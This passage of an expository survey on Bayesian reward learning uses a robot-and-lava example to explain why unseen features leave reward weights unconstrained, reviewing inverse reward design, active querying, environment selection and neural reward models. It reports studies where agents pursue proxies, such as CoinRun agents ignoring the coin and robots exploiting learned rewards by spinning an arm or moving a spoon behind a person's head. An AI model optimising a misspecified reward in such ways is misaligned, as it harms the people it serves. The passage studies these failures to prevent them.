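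The measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score, a weakness the reviews don't mention. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target or how long their detours were. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the IRD posterior from that of the risk-averse planner, since the literal robot has neither. The two-path example suggests that the posterior alone would do little, but a third robot that maximised expected reward under the posterior would have tested this directly.

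To find the best planner for the full experiment, the researchers ran a preliminary comparison using the feature encodings of the first two conditions. The results for those conditions may therefore slightly overstate how well the method works. The raw-observation result is better evidence in this respect because that condition was not used in the comparison.

It would also help to know whether IRD does better than a robot that avoids any cell unlike those in training. In the unseen-lava condition, such a robot would avoid lava without inferring any rewards. IRD should have an advantage when something new is a mixture of familiar things. If a cell is half grass and half dirt and both weights are known, every sample gives the cell the same value, so Rob can cross it. A robot that avoids everything new would go around it. Lavaland's only new terrain is lava, so the experiments can't show this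 advantage.

### Mud in a simulated village

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested a related method in a more realistic setting, a 3-D simulation of a village with grass, asphalt and mud. A wheeled robot had to plan paths it could physically drive. A person drove the robot around an area without mud and stayed almost entirely on the asphalt. The researchers then gave the learned reward to the robot's planner in three test scenarios with mud.

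Their method chooses one set of weights at the end of training, so the robot doesn't have to plan with many rewards at once. It measures uncertainty about each weight by entropy, scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (a uniform distribution). If the entropy is at least 0.99, the method sets the weight to −2, the lowest value allowed. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. The researchers tried a nearly uniform prior and an informed prior that encoded preferences between terrains. They compared both with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which left the mud weight at zero because mud never appeared in training.

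| Scenario | Nearly uniform prior | Informed prior | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, share of path in mud | 20.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| 1, path length | 336 | 343 | 327 |
| 2, share of path in mud | 0% | 0% | 17.2% |
| 2, path length | 436 | 431 | 267 |
| 3, share of path in mud | 0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| 3, path length | 455 | 493 | 465 |

Each figure is an average of five runs. Both Bayesian versions avoided mud entirely in two of the three scenarios. In the second scenario, they took paths more than 60% longer to do so. In the third, the version with the nearly uniform prior took a slightly shorter path than the baseline.

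But risk aversion did not contribute to this result. The entropy of the mud weight was 0.981 with the nearly uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Both are below the 0.99 threshold, so the method used the posterior means for mud, −0.687 and −1.253. A robot that maximised expected reward would have used the same weights.

The mean mud weight of −0.687 comes almost entirely from the prior. The researchers allowed each weight to be −2, −1, 0 or 1 and ruled out rewards in which all three weights are equal. The demonstrations set asphalt at 1. If grass is not 1, mud can take any of the four values, which average −0.5. If grass is 1, mud cannot be 1, and the other three values average −1. With a 37.4% probability that grass is 1, mud has a mean of −0.687 and an entropy of 0.981, which match the values Ellis and colleagues report. The demonstrations affect the mud weight only by changing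 the probability that grass is 1.

A stricter threshold would have triggered the worst-case rule but not separated mud from grass. The grass weight had an entropy of 0.974, almost as high as the mud weight's, because the driver had avoided grass. At a threshold of 0.95, the version with the nearly uniform prior sets both weights to −2, so the robot would have no reason to prefer grass, which it had seen in training, to unfamiliar mud.

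The experiment shows that a moderately negative weight on an unseen terrain can keep a simulated robot away from it with an acceptable loss in performance. But the robot had several advantages: the simulator supplied the correct terrain labels, the robot mapped the area beforehand, and mud had its own indicator.

### Cautious planners since 2025

More recent systems use risk-averse planning on real robots. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road driving system that learns from human driving and predicts a distribution of costs for each patch of ground. To plan, such a system has to reduce each distribution to a single number, commonly the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a standard normal lava weight, this average is −1.27 at α = 0.25 and −2.06 at α = 0.05. Unlike the minimum of a set of samples, this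 average doesn't keep falling as the number of samples grows.

Triest and colleagues report that predicting the parts of the map hidden from the sensors, together with planning for risk, reduced navigation errors by up to 80% in hardware tests, and the robot drove 5% faster. This is good evidence for being cautious about ground the robot can't see properly. But the researchers did not withhold a terrain from training, so the result doesn't show what the system would do with a terrain it had never seen, like the lava in Lavaland.

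*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) puts more information into the prior. Its method starts from the judgements of a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. It then learns from videos of people, inferring risk from the places they avoid and the detours they make. Such a prior could in principle distinguish lava from gold, which the worst-case rule cannot do. A later section considers how far to trust vision-language models.

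*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) shows how too much caution can stop a robot from making progress. The researchers trained a four-legged robot at several levels of risk aversion and commanded it to walk at full speed over a ramp and over grass that hid soccer cones. At the more cautious setting of α = 0.05, it stopped advancing on the ramp and when a cone trapped its foot. At α = 0.25, it took larger steps and got over the cones. A policy trained without risk aversion was faster but more likely to lose its balance. The same trade-off between safety and progress applies to uncertainty about what the designers want, although the uncertainty in this experiment was about what would happen to the robot.

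Their system sets the level of caution during the walk by trying different policies and favouring those that earn more reward. Rob can't adjust his caution this way, because he doesn't know the lava weight in the reward he would need to measure his success.

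## Choosing environments and questions that constrain the weight

A cautious planner can keep Rob off the lava, but Rob will also avoid gold until he has evidence about both weights. More data provide that evidence only if they include a feature difference outside the span of those already collected. We can use the earlier rank test to check whether a proposed question would add such a difference if we add the question's feature difference to X as a new row.

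In the running example, paths D, E, F and G give X a rank of 3 and leave only the lava weight unconstrained. The columns are in the order grass, dirt, target, lava. Comparing A with B adds the row (−2, 5, 0, 0), which is already in the span of the existing rows. Comparing H with J adds (0, 4, 0, −1), which raises the rank to 4. This row constrains the lava weight even though it also involves dirt, because the earlier data already constrain the dirt weight.

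Each new difference removes at most one unconstrained direction. Suppose neither lava nor mud appeared in training, and the only new path crosses one cell of each. Alice's answers about that path constrain the sum of the two weights, but Rob still can't choose between a muddy path and a lava path.

### What an active learner asks about

An active learner is a program that chooses its own questions, usually the ones from which it expects to learn most. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, score a question by its expected information gain:

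gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, here the uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second term subtracts the part of that uncertainty due to Alice's unreliability. Without it, the learner would favor questions about two equally good paths, which she answers at random.

Now suppose that every option comes from the training trajectories. As before, split the weights into a constrained part v and an unconstrained part z. The probability of each answer depends on v alone, so the whole gain is a gain about v. If z is independent of v in the prior, it stays independent after any amount of training data, and

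P(answer | z) = Σ P(answer | v) p(v)

where the sum runs over v. The right-hand side doesn't contain z. Alice's answer is therefore equally probable whatever z is, and the expected information about z is exactly zero.

In a numerical example, grass is worth either −3 or −2 and lava either 0 or −50. The four combinations are equally probable, β = 1, and the other weights are known.

| Question | Expected gain about grass | Expected gain about lava |
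|---|---|---|
| A or B, on the training map | 0.16 bits | 0 |
| H or J, on a map with lava | 0 | 0.93 bits |

If the learner could ask either question, it would start with H or J. On the training map, it can ask only about paths like A and B, and after Alice has chosen A four times, asking again would gain only about 0.01 bits. An engineer who ends the questions once the best available gain is small will stop there, with the lava weight as uncertain as it was at the start. A small gain shows that the learner has run out of useful questions on this map, but it may still not know the reward.

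The result requires z and v to be independent, and a common computational shortcut breaks that condition. Mindermann and colleagues represent the belief as a finite list of reward vectors drawn at random. Each vector has one grass weight and one lava weight, so when Alice's answers about grass and dirt narrow the list to a single vector, they also fix the lava weight, although she has revealed nothing about lava. In a simulation that takes the true reward from the list, that lava weight will be correct. But a real person's reward is almost certainly not on the list, and the vector closest to it on grass and dirt has an arbitrary lava weight.

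### Comparing inferior options on one map

Questions about the training environment can still reveal a weight that the designer overlooked, if the feature varies there. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Its designer, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. The best flight in the training set is a $7 nonstop. She first gives price a weight of −1, and the program picks a $6 flight with a layover. She then adds a weight of −5 for stops, and the program picks the $7 flight. Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes, and the program buys a cheap one she didn't want from the next set of flights.

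The training set included red-eyes, but its $7 flight is the best whether or not they are penalized. Alice's finished proxy shows which flight she likes best but little about how she ranks the others. Under the active method, she therefore chooses between two reward functions that both put a weight of 0 on stops and lead to inferior flights. One leads to the $6 red-eye and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the second. If the two flights are otherwise alike and she makes no mistake, her choice means she would pay more than $2 to avoid a red-eye.

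If no training flight had included an overnight leg, both reward functions in any such question would have led to a daytime flight, and her answer could not have depended on the red-eye weight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit, cite Lavaland as the example, and suggest designing new environments to address it.

They tested the method with simulated answers in two domains. In one, the program picks from 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the other, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid, and the features are its distances from 20 hot and cold objects. The program asked 20 questions about a single training environment and then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new ones.

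Small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers. Larger questions did better at first because they quickly establish the best behaviour. After that, further progress requires comparisons between inferior options. Choosing questions by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and a greedy method of building a question that needs little computation did as well as searching through 10,000 random ones.

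The researchers also tried questions in which most of the weights are fixed and Alice sets one or a few others, for instance with a slider. The program could infer a quadratic reward from her answers, even though every reward function it showed her was linear. When the program was built on the false assumption that the true reward was linear too, its posterior was confident and its regret in new environments was high.

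These experiments can't show how the method handles an absent feature. Each of the 100 flights has 20 continuous random numbers, so every feature varies, and the differences almost certainly have the full rank of 20. The grid may be an accidental exception, because if the researchers placed its 20 objects independently, there is an 87% chance that at least two share a cell. The program then can't determine those two objects' weights separately, and a test map that puts the objects in different cells would reveal this ambiguity.

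### A separate proxy for each map

The most direct way to obtain new feature differences is to use several maps. Writing one reward that works on all of them is tedious, because a change that fixes one map often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combine the proxies with

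P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × Π P(proxy i | w, environment i)

Each factor is the IRD likelihood for one map. The formula assumes that the designer writes each proxy with only that map in mind.

This method correctly handles features that are missing from some maps. Suppose lava appears on one map out of five. Alice gives it −50 there and leaves it at 0 on the other four. Averaging the five proxies would put lava at −10. In the formula, all the evidence about the lava weight comes from the one map with lava.

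In the first user study, 30 participants recruited online used sliders to design rewards for five gridworlds with five terrain types. Each participant did this twice, once with a separate reward for each map and once with a single reward for all five. Ratner and colleagues then measured regret on 100 new maps. Separate design took less time, led to lower regret, and received a higher average rating for speed and ease (5.49 versus 2.35). In a second study, 60 people tuned how a robot arm moves around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, separate design reduced time by 51% and regret by 70% on average.

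The researchers then varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Separate design had the clearest advantage when each map had three or four. With all five, a designer has to weigh all of them against each other on every map, which is as hard as writing a single reward. With only two, the trade-offs are easy under either method.

An engineer can therefore spread rare terrains over several maps and still make Alice's job easier, as long as the maps share some terrains. Suppose Alice makes no mistakes, one map has only grass and dirt, and the other has only lava and mud. Rob can learn the ratio of the grass and dirt weights from the first map, and the ratio of the lava and mud weights from the second. The combined feature differences have full rank, but Rob still doesn't know whether to cross grass or lava. Adding dirt to the second map would link the two pairs.

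Participants finished sooner on easy maps, where many different rewards produce the desired path, but the rewards learned from these maps had higher regret. When many rewards work, the designer finds one quickly, but her choice rules out few of the others.

Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path they were supposed to produce, so the study tests how well people can turn a known goal into weights. A designer who sees lava on a map for the first time must also decide how bad it is, which may take longer and produce more mistakes.

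### Choosing the next map

When there are thousands of possible maps, the designer can look at only a few. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the program choose which ones.

1. The designer writes a proxy for the current environments, and the program updates its posterior.
2. The program draws a set of candidate environments from a simulator.
3. For each candidate, it estimates how much the designer's next proxy would reduce the entropy of the posterior.
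4. It shows her the candidate with the largest expected reduction, and she revises her reward.

A candidate map scores well if plausible rewards lead to different behaviour on it. The map with paths H and J scores well because Rob's route depends on the lava weight. A program that can choose maps can therefore identify lava as something it needs to ask about.

He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from obstacles, and the candidate scenes differed in where the cars and traffic cones stood. They compared the program's choices with random scenes and with the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to the lowest regret. In another study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution wrote rewards over four rounds. The rewards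 they wrote for the program's scenes led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the current reward caused a crash on a road with only two other cars. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had already fixed, so testers may learn more by looking for scenes on which plausible rewards disagree than by looking only for hard ones.

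But the program can propose only arrangements of cars, cones and lanes. He and Dragan acknowledge in a footnote that their method works best if the development scenes include everything the car will meet in deployment. A designer who notices a missing feature can add it, and the program then recomputes the posterior, with one more weight, from all her earlier proxies. If the feature never varied in the earlier scenes, the new weight starts from its prior.

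Larian and colleagues choose environments by counting constraints, since they proved that no amount of feedback from one environment is always enough. Their simulated teacher, which knows the true weights, lists every distinct constraint that any demonstration, correction, comparison or emergency stop could produce on any training map. It then repeatedly picks the map that adds the most uncovered constraints until the chosen maps cover the whole list, and selects pieces of feedback in the same way. A second teacher spreads the same amount of feedback evenly over the maps.

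The experiment used 50 generated maps for each of two domains, with 10 held out. One domain was a plain gridworld, and the other was a lava world with reward weights of −8 for touching lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. On the held-out maps, the rewards learned from the greedy teacher had zero regret in the plain gridworld and close to zero in the lava world, for every type of feedback. Evenly distributed feedback left some regret in both domains.

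| Feedback | Plain grid, greedy | Plain grid, even | Lava world, greedy | Lava world, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The table gives the average number of maps each teacher used. In most rows the greedy teacher used only slightly fewer maps, so its advantage came mainly from which maps and feedback it chose.

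Under even teaching in the lava world, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons, although a stop usually carries less information. In a separate test with five pieces of feedback from a single map, stops narrowed down the reward least and demonstrations most. But a teacher tends to stop a run when it is about to enter lava, so the stopped run and its continuation differ in lava contact. Random pairs of paths rarely do, so an engineer who wants comparisons should build pairs that differ in this feature.

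A real engineer can't copy the greedy teacher exactly, because listing the constraints requires knowing which of two paths is better under the true reward. She can instead select maps by rank, which depends only on the available paths. At each step she picks the map that raises the rank of X most. Each map she picks removes at least one unconstrained direction, so she never needs more maps than there were unconstrained directions at the start. Selecting by rank also finds hazards sooner than counting constraints. A teacher who counts constraints would pick a map with forty new trade-offs between grass and dirt before a map with one lava path, even if grass and dirt are already in the span and the first map adds nothing to the rank.

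### How few environments can be enough

An experimenter who can set the dynamics freely needs few environments. Amin and Singh prove that a number proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to determine the rewards of d states to within ε, with rewards scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. They assume that the expert always acts optimally and that the experimenter can see the expert's full policy.

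The experimenter first looks for the best and worst states. She groups the states into pairs and, in each pair, lets the expert stay or switch to the other state. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. Next, in each of the remaining states, she offers the expert a choice between staying there permanently and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. She raises α if the expert gambles and lowers it if the expert stays.

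Suppose the four states are the terrains, with rewards of 10 for the target, −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and −50 for lava. An expert on grass is indifferent when the gamble has a 21.7% chance of lava, since 0.217 × (−50) + 0.783 × 10 is about −3. Seven halvings narrow that probability to a range of 0.8 percentage points, or about half a point of reward. The search narrows the probability for dirt at the same time. Lava causes no special difficulty because the experimenter gave the expert access to it from the start.

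Amin and Singh consider that much control unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. In each round, the greedy method drew ten candidate mazes, estimated how much each would shrink the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour so far, and chose the one with the largest guaranteed reduction.

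After 25 rounds, the greedy method's largest error on any cell was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached 0.97 by round 16. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5. Random selection seemed to stop improving, and Amin and Singh suggest that typical mazes may have provided no new information. They also prove that the greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to come within a given margin of the best possible strategy.

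If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, two environments are enough when the second supplies every difference that deployment requires and the first lacks. Rolland and colleagues' rank condition covers the harder case, in which each combination of state and action can have its own reward. A small example shows how two experts can be enough in that case.

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, X and Y, and can stay or try to move to the other, with a discount factor of 0.5. We can assign any number v to each room and add to every reward the current room's v minus half the expected v of the next room. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum on average to the starting room's v, whatever the agent does. An expert therefore behaves the same, so observing it in one environment can never rule out such a change.

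In the first environment the door always opens, and in the second it jams with probability δ. A changed reward has to fit the experts in both. Staying in X adds 0.5 v(X) in either environment, so v must be the same in both. Moving from X adds v(X) − 0.5 v(Y) in the first environment and v(X) − 0.5 v(Y) + 0.5 δ (v(Y) − v(X)) in the second. These amounts are equal only if δ is zero or v(X) equals v(Y). If the door ever jams, the reward is therefore determined up to a constant added to every reward. This corresponds to Rolland and colleagues' requirement of rank 2n − 1 for n states, which is 3 here.

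The condition's weakness is that it holds equally for a door that jams 1% of the time and one that jams half the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the experts are only close to optimal, a reward can fail to transfer even when the environments satisfy the condition. If v(X) and v(Y) differ by 2, the value of staying in X relative to staying in Y is off by one point.

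| Chance that the door jams | Rank | Mismatch between the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.5 |

If both experts' policies are known exactly, a mismatch of 0.01 is enough to reject the wrong reward. But an error of that size can easily arise if an expert is slightly careless, or if the policy is estimated from a few hundred observed actions. The engineer should therefore choose environments that differ a lot, and check singular values as well as rank, as with the matrix X.

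### Terrain that first appears in deployment

If nobody can list all the terrains in advance, the robot can ask about them after encountering them. Liampas collects environments from deployment into batches and asks about each batch. A question offers several reward functions, and the person picks the best one separately for every map in the batch. The updated posterior becomes the prior for the next batch, and risk-averse planning is meant to keep the robot safe in the meantime. Asking for one overall answer per batch would take less effort, but in Liampas's trials the posterior then failed to converge on a reward.

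To imitate unfamiliar terrain, Liampas set some features to zero on all the early maps and let more vary with each new batch. Each of the six batches had five maps and two questions, with simulated answers. The planners reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 in runs where every feature varied from the start.

The figure of 40 is questionable because the fortieth answer comes at the end of the fourth batch of ten, before the fifth and sixth batches introduce their new features. Those features had been zero on every map until then, so no answer could have depended on their weights. They may have hardly mattered on the test maps. But Liampas's program also assigns its probabilities to a fixed set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. If that set is a finite random sample, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, the program could have inferred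 the missing weights by eliminating other candidates. An experiment with a true reward from outside the set would show how many answers new terrain requires.

Waiting for deployment also means that the robot has to reach the lava before anyone can ask about it. Invented trajectories avoid that risk, because a person can judge a run that no robot has driven. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, ReQueST, which He and Dragan cite as synthesising the whole environment and asking for reward labels. If the generator can depict lava, one label for a lava cell and one for a dirt cell give the missing difference. A generator that has learned only from runs over grass and dirt has no examples of lava.

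Whichever method the engineer uses, someone therefore has to be able to supply the missing feature. This can take little effort if the feature is on her list but absent from the maps. The null-space check identifies the direction, and she can write two options that differ along it without building a map. For example, she can ask whether Alice would cross one lava cell to avoid four extra dirt cells. If Alice is reliable, her answer shows whether the lava weight is above or below −4, and further questions with longer or shorter detours narrow it down. In the original story, though, Alice never considered lava, so an engineer working from her list of terrains would have had no reason to ask about it.

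## Learned features and neural reward models

A neural network computes its own features from camera images or text, so it doesn't need a list of terrains. Lava appears in an image as a pattern of pixels even if nobody defined a feature for it. Whether the network gives lava a sensible reward depends on which of its parameters the training comparisons can change, and on what determines the rest.

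### A linear layer on a frozen network

In many reward models for text, a pretrained network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and a final layer, called the head, computes the reward θ · z. If the engineer freezes the network and trains only the head, the entries of z are the features and θ contains their weights. The linear results then apply exactly, with one column of X for each entry of z.

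*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including the Bayesian calculation for this case. Each weight starts with a normal prior of variance 1/λ. After training, the inverse of the covariance matrix is approximately

H = Σ s (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected response. The factor s is at most 1/4 and is largest for pairs with nearly equal rewards. If a direction u is at right angles to every difference, then Hu = λu. The variance along u is still 1/λ, and the most probable weight is still 0. A head trained without a penalty keeps its random initial weight there, as any linear reward does.

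Other recent Bayesian reward models also represent uncertainty in the last layer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the same kind of approximation to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final-layer weights as random. A linear head with 512 weights has unconstrained directions if it is trained on fewer than 512 comparisons. With tens of thousands of comparisons, directions with exactly zero spread are rare because embeddings tend to differ a little in every direction, as in the Lavaland condition with raw observations. But a direction with very little spread still has a posterior variance close to 1/λ.

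An unfamiliar input usually lies partly within the difference span. Suppose one entry of the embedding measures how rough the ground looks and another how hot it looks. Dirt is (0, 0), grass is (1, 0) and lava is (0.5, 1). Alice's choices put grass two points below dirt, so the roughness weight is −2. No training comparison varied in heat, so a penalised head gives heat a weight of 0, even though it is the property that matters most. The head therefore puts lava one point below dirt and one point above grass.

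### When the whole network trains

If the engineer also trains the earlier layers, the reward for lava can change even though no training map contains lava. This can happen even in a network with one hidden unit. The unit multiplies the grass count by a and the lava count by b, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output layer multiplies this by c. Initially a = 1 and c = −1, so a grass cell is worth −1. Training continues in small gradient steps until a grass cell is worth −3, with a = 1.73 and c = −1.73. The lava count is always zero in training, so b never changes, but if b is positive, the change in c still changes the reward for lava.

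| Initial value of b | Lava's reward before training | Lava's reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −3.46 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.69 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

All three networks give the same rewards on every training map. In the first two, lava became worse because its reward shares the parameter c with grass, so Alice's answers about grass rescaled a number set by the random initialisation. In a large network that reads pixels, nearly every parameter is shared in this way, so architecture, initialisation and pretraining all affect how what the network learns about grass changes its reward for lava.

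A network can nevertheless learn a useful feature by itself. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) prove this for a reward that depends on one hidden direction θ* through a polynomial, r(x) = σ(θ* · x). A two-layer network is trained on inputs with noisy reward labels. Under their assumptions, a constant fraction of its first-layer units align with θ*, and a penalised regression then fits the last layer. They also note that a small average error on the original data doesn't by itself ensure a good policy. Their bound multiplies the prediction error by a measure of how well the weighted training data cover the inputs that the optimised policy favours.

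The proof assumes normally distributed inputs with equal variance in every direction, so it doesn't cover a feature that is constant in training. Suppose θ* had a component of 0.6 on grass and 0.8 on lava, and the lava input were always zero in training. The labels would then depend on grass alone. The units in this model have weight vectors of length one, so a unit that aligned fully with grass would have zero weight on lava. The network would predict every training reward correctly but treat lava as harmless.

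### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on this kind of ambiguity studied a policy rather than a learned reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agents received the correct reward, 10 points for the coin and nothing else. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

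The training algorithm also includes a critic, a network that predicts future reward from what is on the screen, which makes it somewhat closer to a reward model. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic and the policy had generalised differently from the same experience.

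A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), confirmed the basic result. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the agent looked for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped using location as a proxy. In the linear model, any variation is enough given unlimited data, but a network can keep relying on a simpler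 feature after the data have begun to contradict it.

In another maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

### Accurate reward models that fail when optimised

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned the reward itself for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

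| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave its own failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the failures weren't due to poor optimisation.

In the feeding task, almost every training run approached the mouth from the front. On that side, the distance to the mouth and the signed distance, which becomes negative behind the mouth, are equal. The network learned to reward a low signed distance. The true and learned rewards are both −10 at 10 cm in front of the mouth, but at 10 cm behind it the true reward is still −10 while the learned reward is +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

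The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in training, so the learned reward gave it a small weight. The optimiser found a policy that spun the arm at speeds far outside the training range, where a small error in that weight had a large effect on the learned reward. The training data constrained this direction weakly, so it was not strictly unconstrained.

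A network that can use any feature of its input can also use irrelevant ones. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reaching reward's input, performance improved drastically. In the scratching task, more data and larger networks did not reliably improve performance, but adding an indicator for a successful scratch did. The opposite problem occurs when a relevant feature is missing. When the input lacked information about the food on the spoon, the learned reward's success in feeding fell from 97% to 4%, even though a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. An engineer who can name a relevant feature should therefore still supply it. A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), treats reward confusion as the reward-learning version of the confusion in CoinRun.

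The comparisons in these experiments were synthetic and the networks were small. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a similar gap in reward models for text. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The models' accuracies on held-out data were nearly equal, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

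The models disagreed much more about optimised outputs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on both the summarisation and the dialogue task. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. The fine-tuning comparisons had left many judgements undetermined, and the pretraining seed influenced how each model made them.

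### What a pretrained model already knows about lava

Web text includes many descriptions of lava, so a language model trained on a large part of it would output warnings against driving a robot into lava. If such a model helps to set the reward, Alice may not need to mention lava. This is a serious objection to treating the reward for lava as unknown. In Bayesian terms, the language model would supply a better prior.

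But this knowledge only helps if the reward head uses it. In the earlier example, the embedding registered heat, but nothing in training led the head to use it. *RewardUQ* provides some evidence that this matters in practice. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from reward models already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs than when they started from the general Qwen 3 models, plausibly because the earlier tuning had made the embeddings more useful for judging responses. However, the experiments didn't withhold a feature from training, so they measure general accuracy, not how well the models judge a feature they haven't seen.

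*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses pretrained knowledge more directly. A robot first learns a linear reward from a person's demonstrations with a few objects. GPT-4o, a language model, then compares the demonstrations with runs the person didn't prefer and writes a short description of what the person wants. When the robot encounters a new object, GPT-4o uses this description to decide which training object plays the same role. If none does, the robot treats the new object as a distractor. For example, if someone has packed a paintbrush and the description is "pack art supplies", the robot gives molding clay the paintbrush's reward and ignores a toothbrush.

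*GIFT* tested its method on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward identified the preferred of two trajectories. The method beat the next best by about 20% when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by about 7% when placing a mug or sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it what the person wanted.

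The last alternative uses pretrained knowledge without the user's data. It did worse on all four tasks and often dismissed confusing but relevant objects as distractors. This is because general knowledge about sketchbooks and laptops can't establish which person the robot is working for. In the packing task, one simulated person packs art supplies and another packs reading material. In the drawer task, one stores valuables and another stores electronics.

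Lava would be a hard case for *GIFT*. Alice's detour round the lawn fits the description "avoid ground that could damage the robot", but it also fits "protect the lawn", which would make lava a distractor. Even under the first description, Rob can give lava only the reward of something he knows, such as grass at −3. On the earlier map, the lava path J would then be worth 4 points and the detour H only 3, so Rob would still drive over the lava. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred descriptions vary unpredictably in how abstract they are, and that the method doesn't abstain when the inference is uncertain. The experiments also gave the language model clean descriptions of the objects. Using a vision-language model to judge risk from images avoids the need for such descriptions, but its risk judgments still have to match the user's.

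Suppose Alice studies volcanoes and has built a heat-proof robot to drive on lava. A prior based on what most people want might give a 95% chance that lava is worth −50 and a 5% chance that it is worth +5. This prior is very good for most users but wrong for Alice, and a thousand more answers about grass and dirt would leave the 95% unchanged. If she chooses J over H just once, Rob can be almost certain that lava is worth +5 to her, because with β = 1 someone who valued it at −50 would almost never make that choice. Pretrained knowledge is also a better source of facts than of trade-offs. Rob can learn from it that lava melts wheels, but not how long a detour Alice would accept to save a cheap robot.

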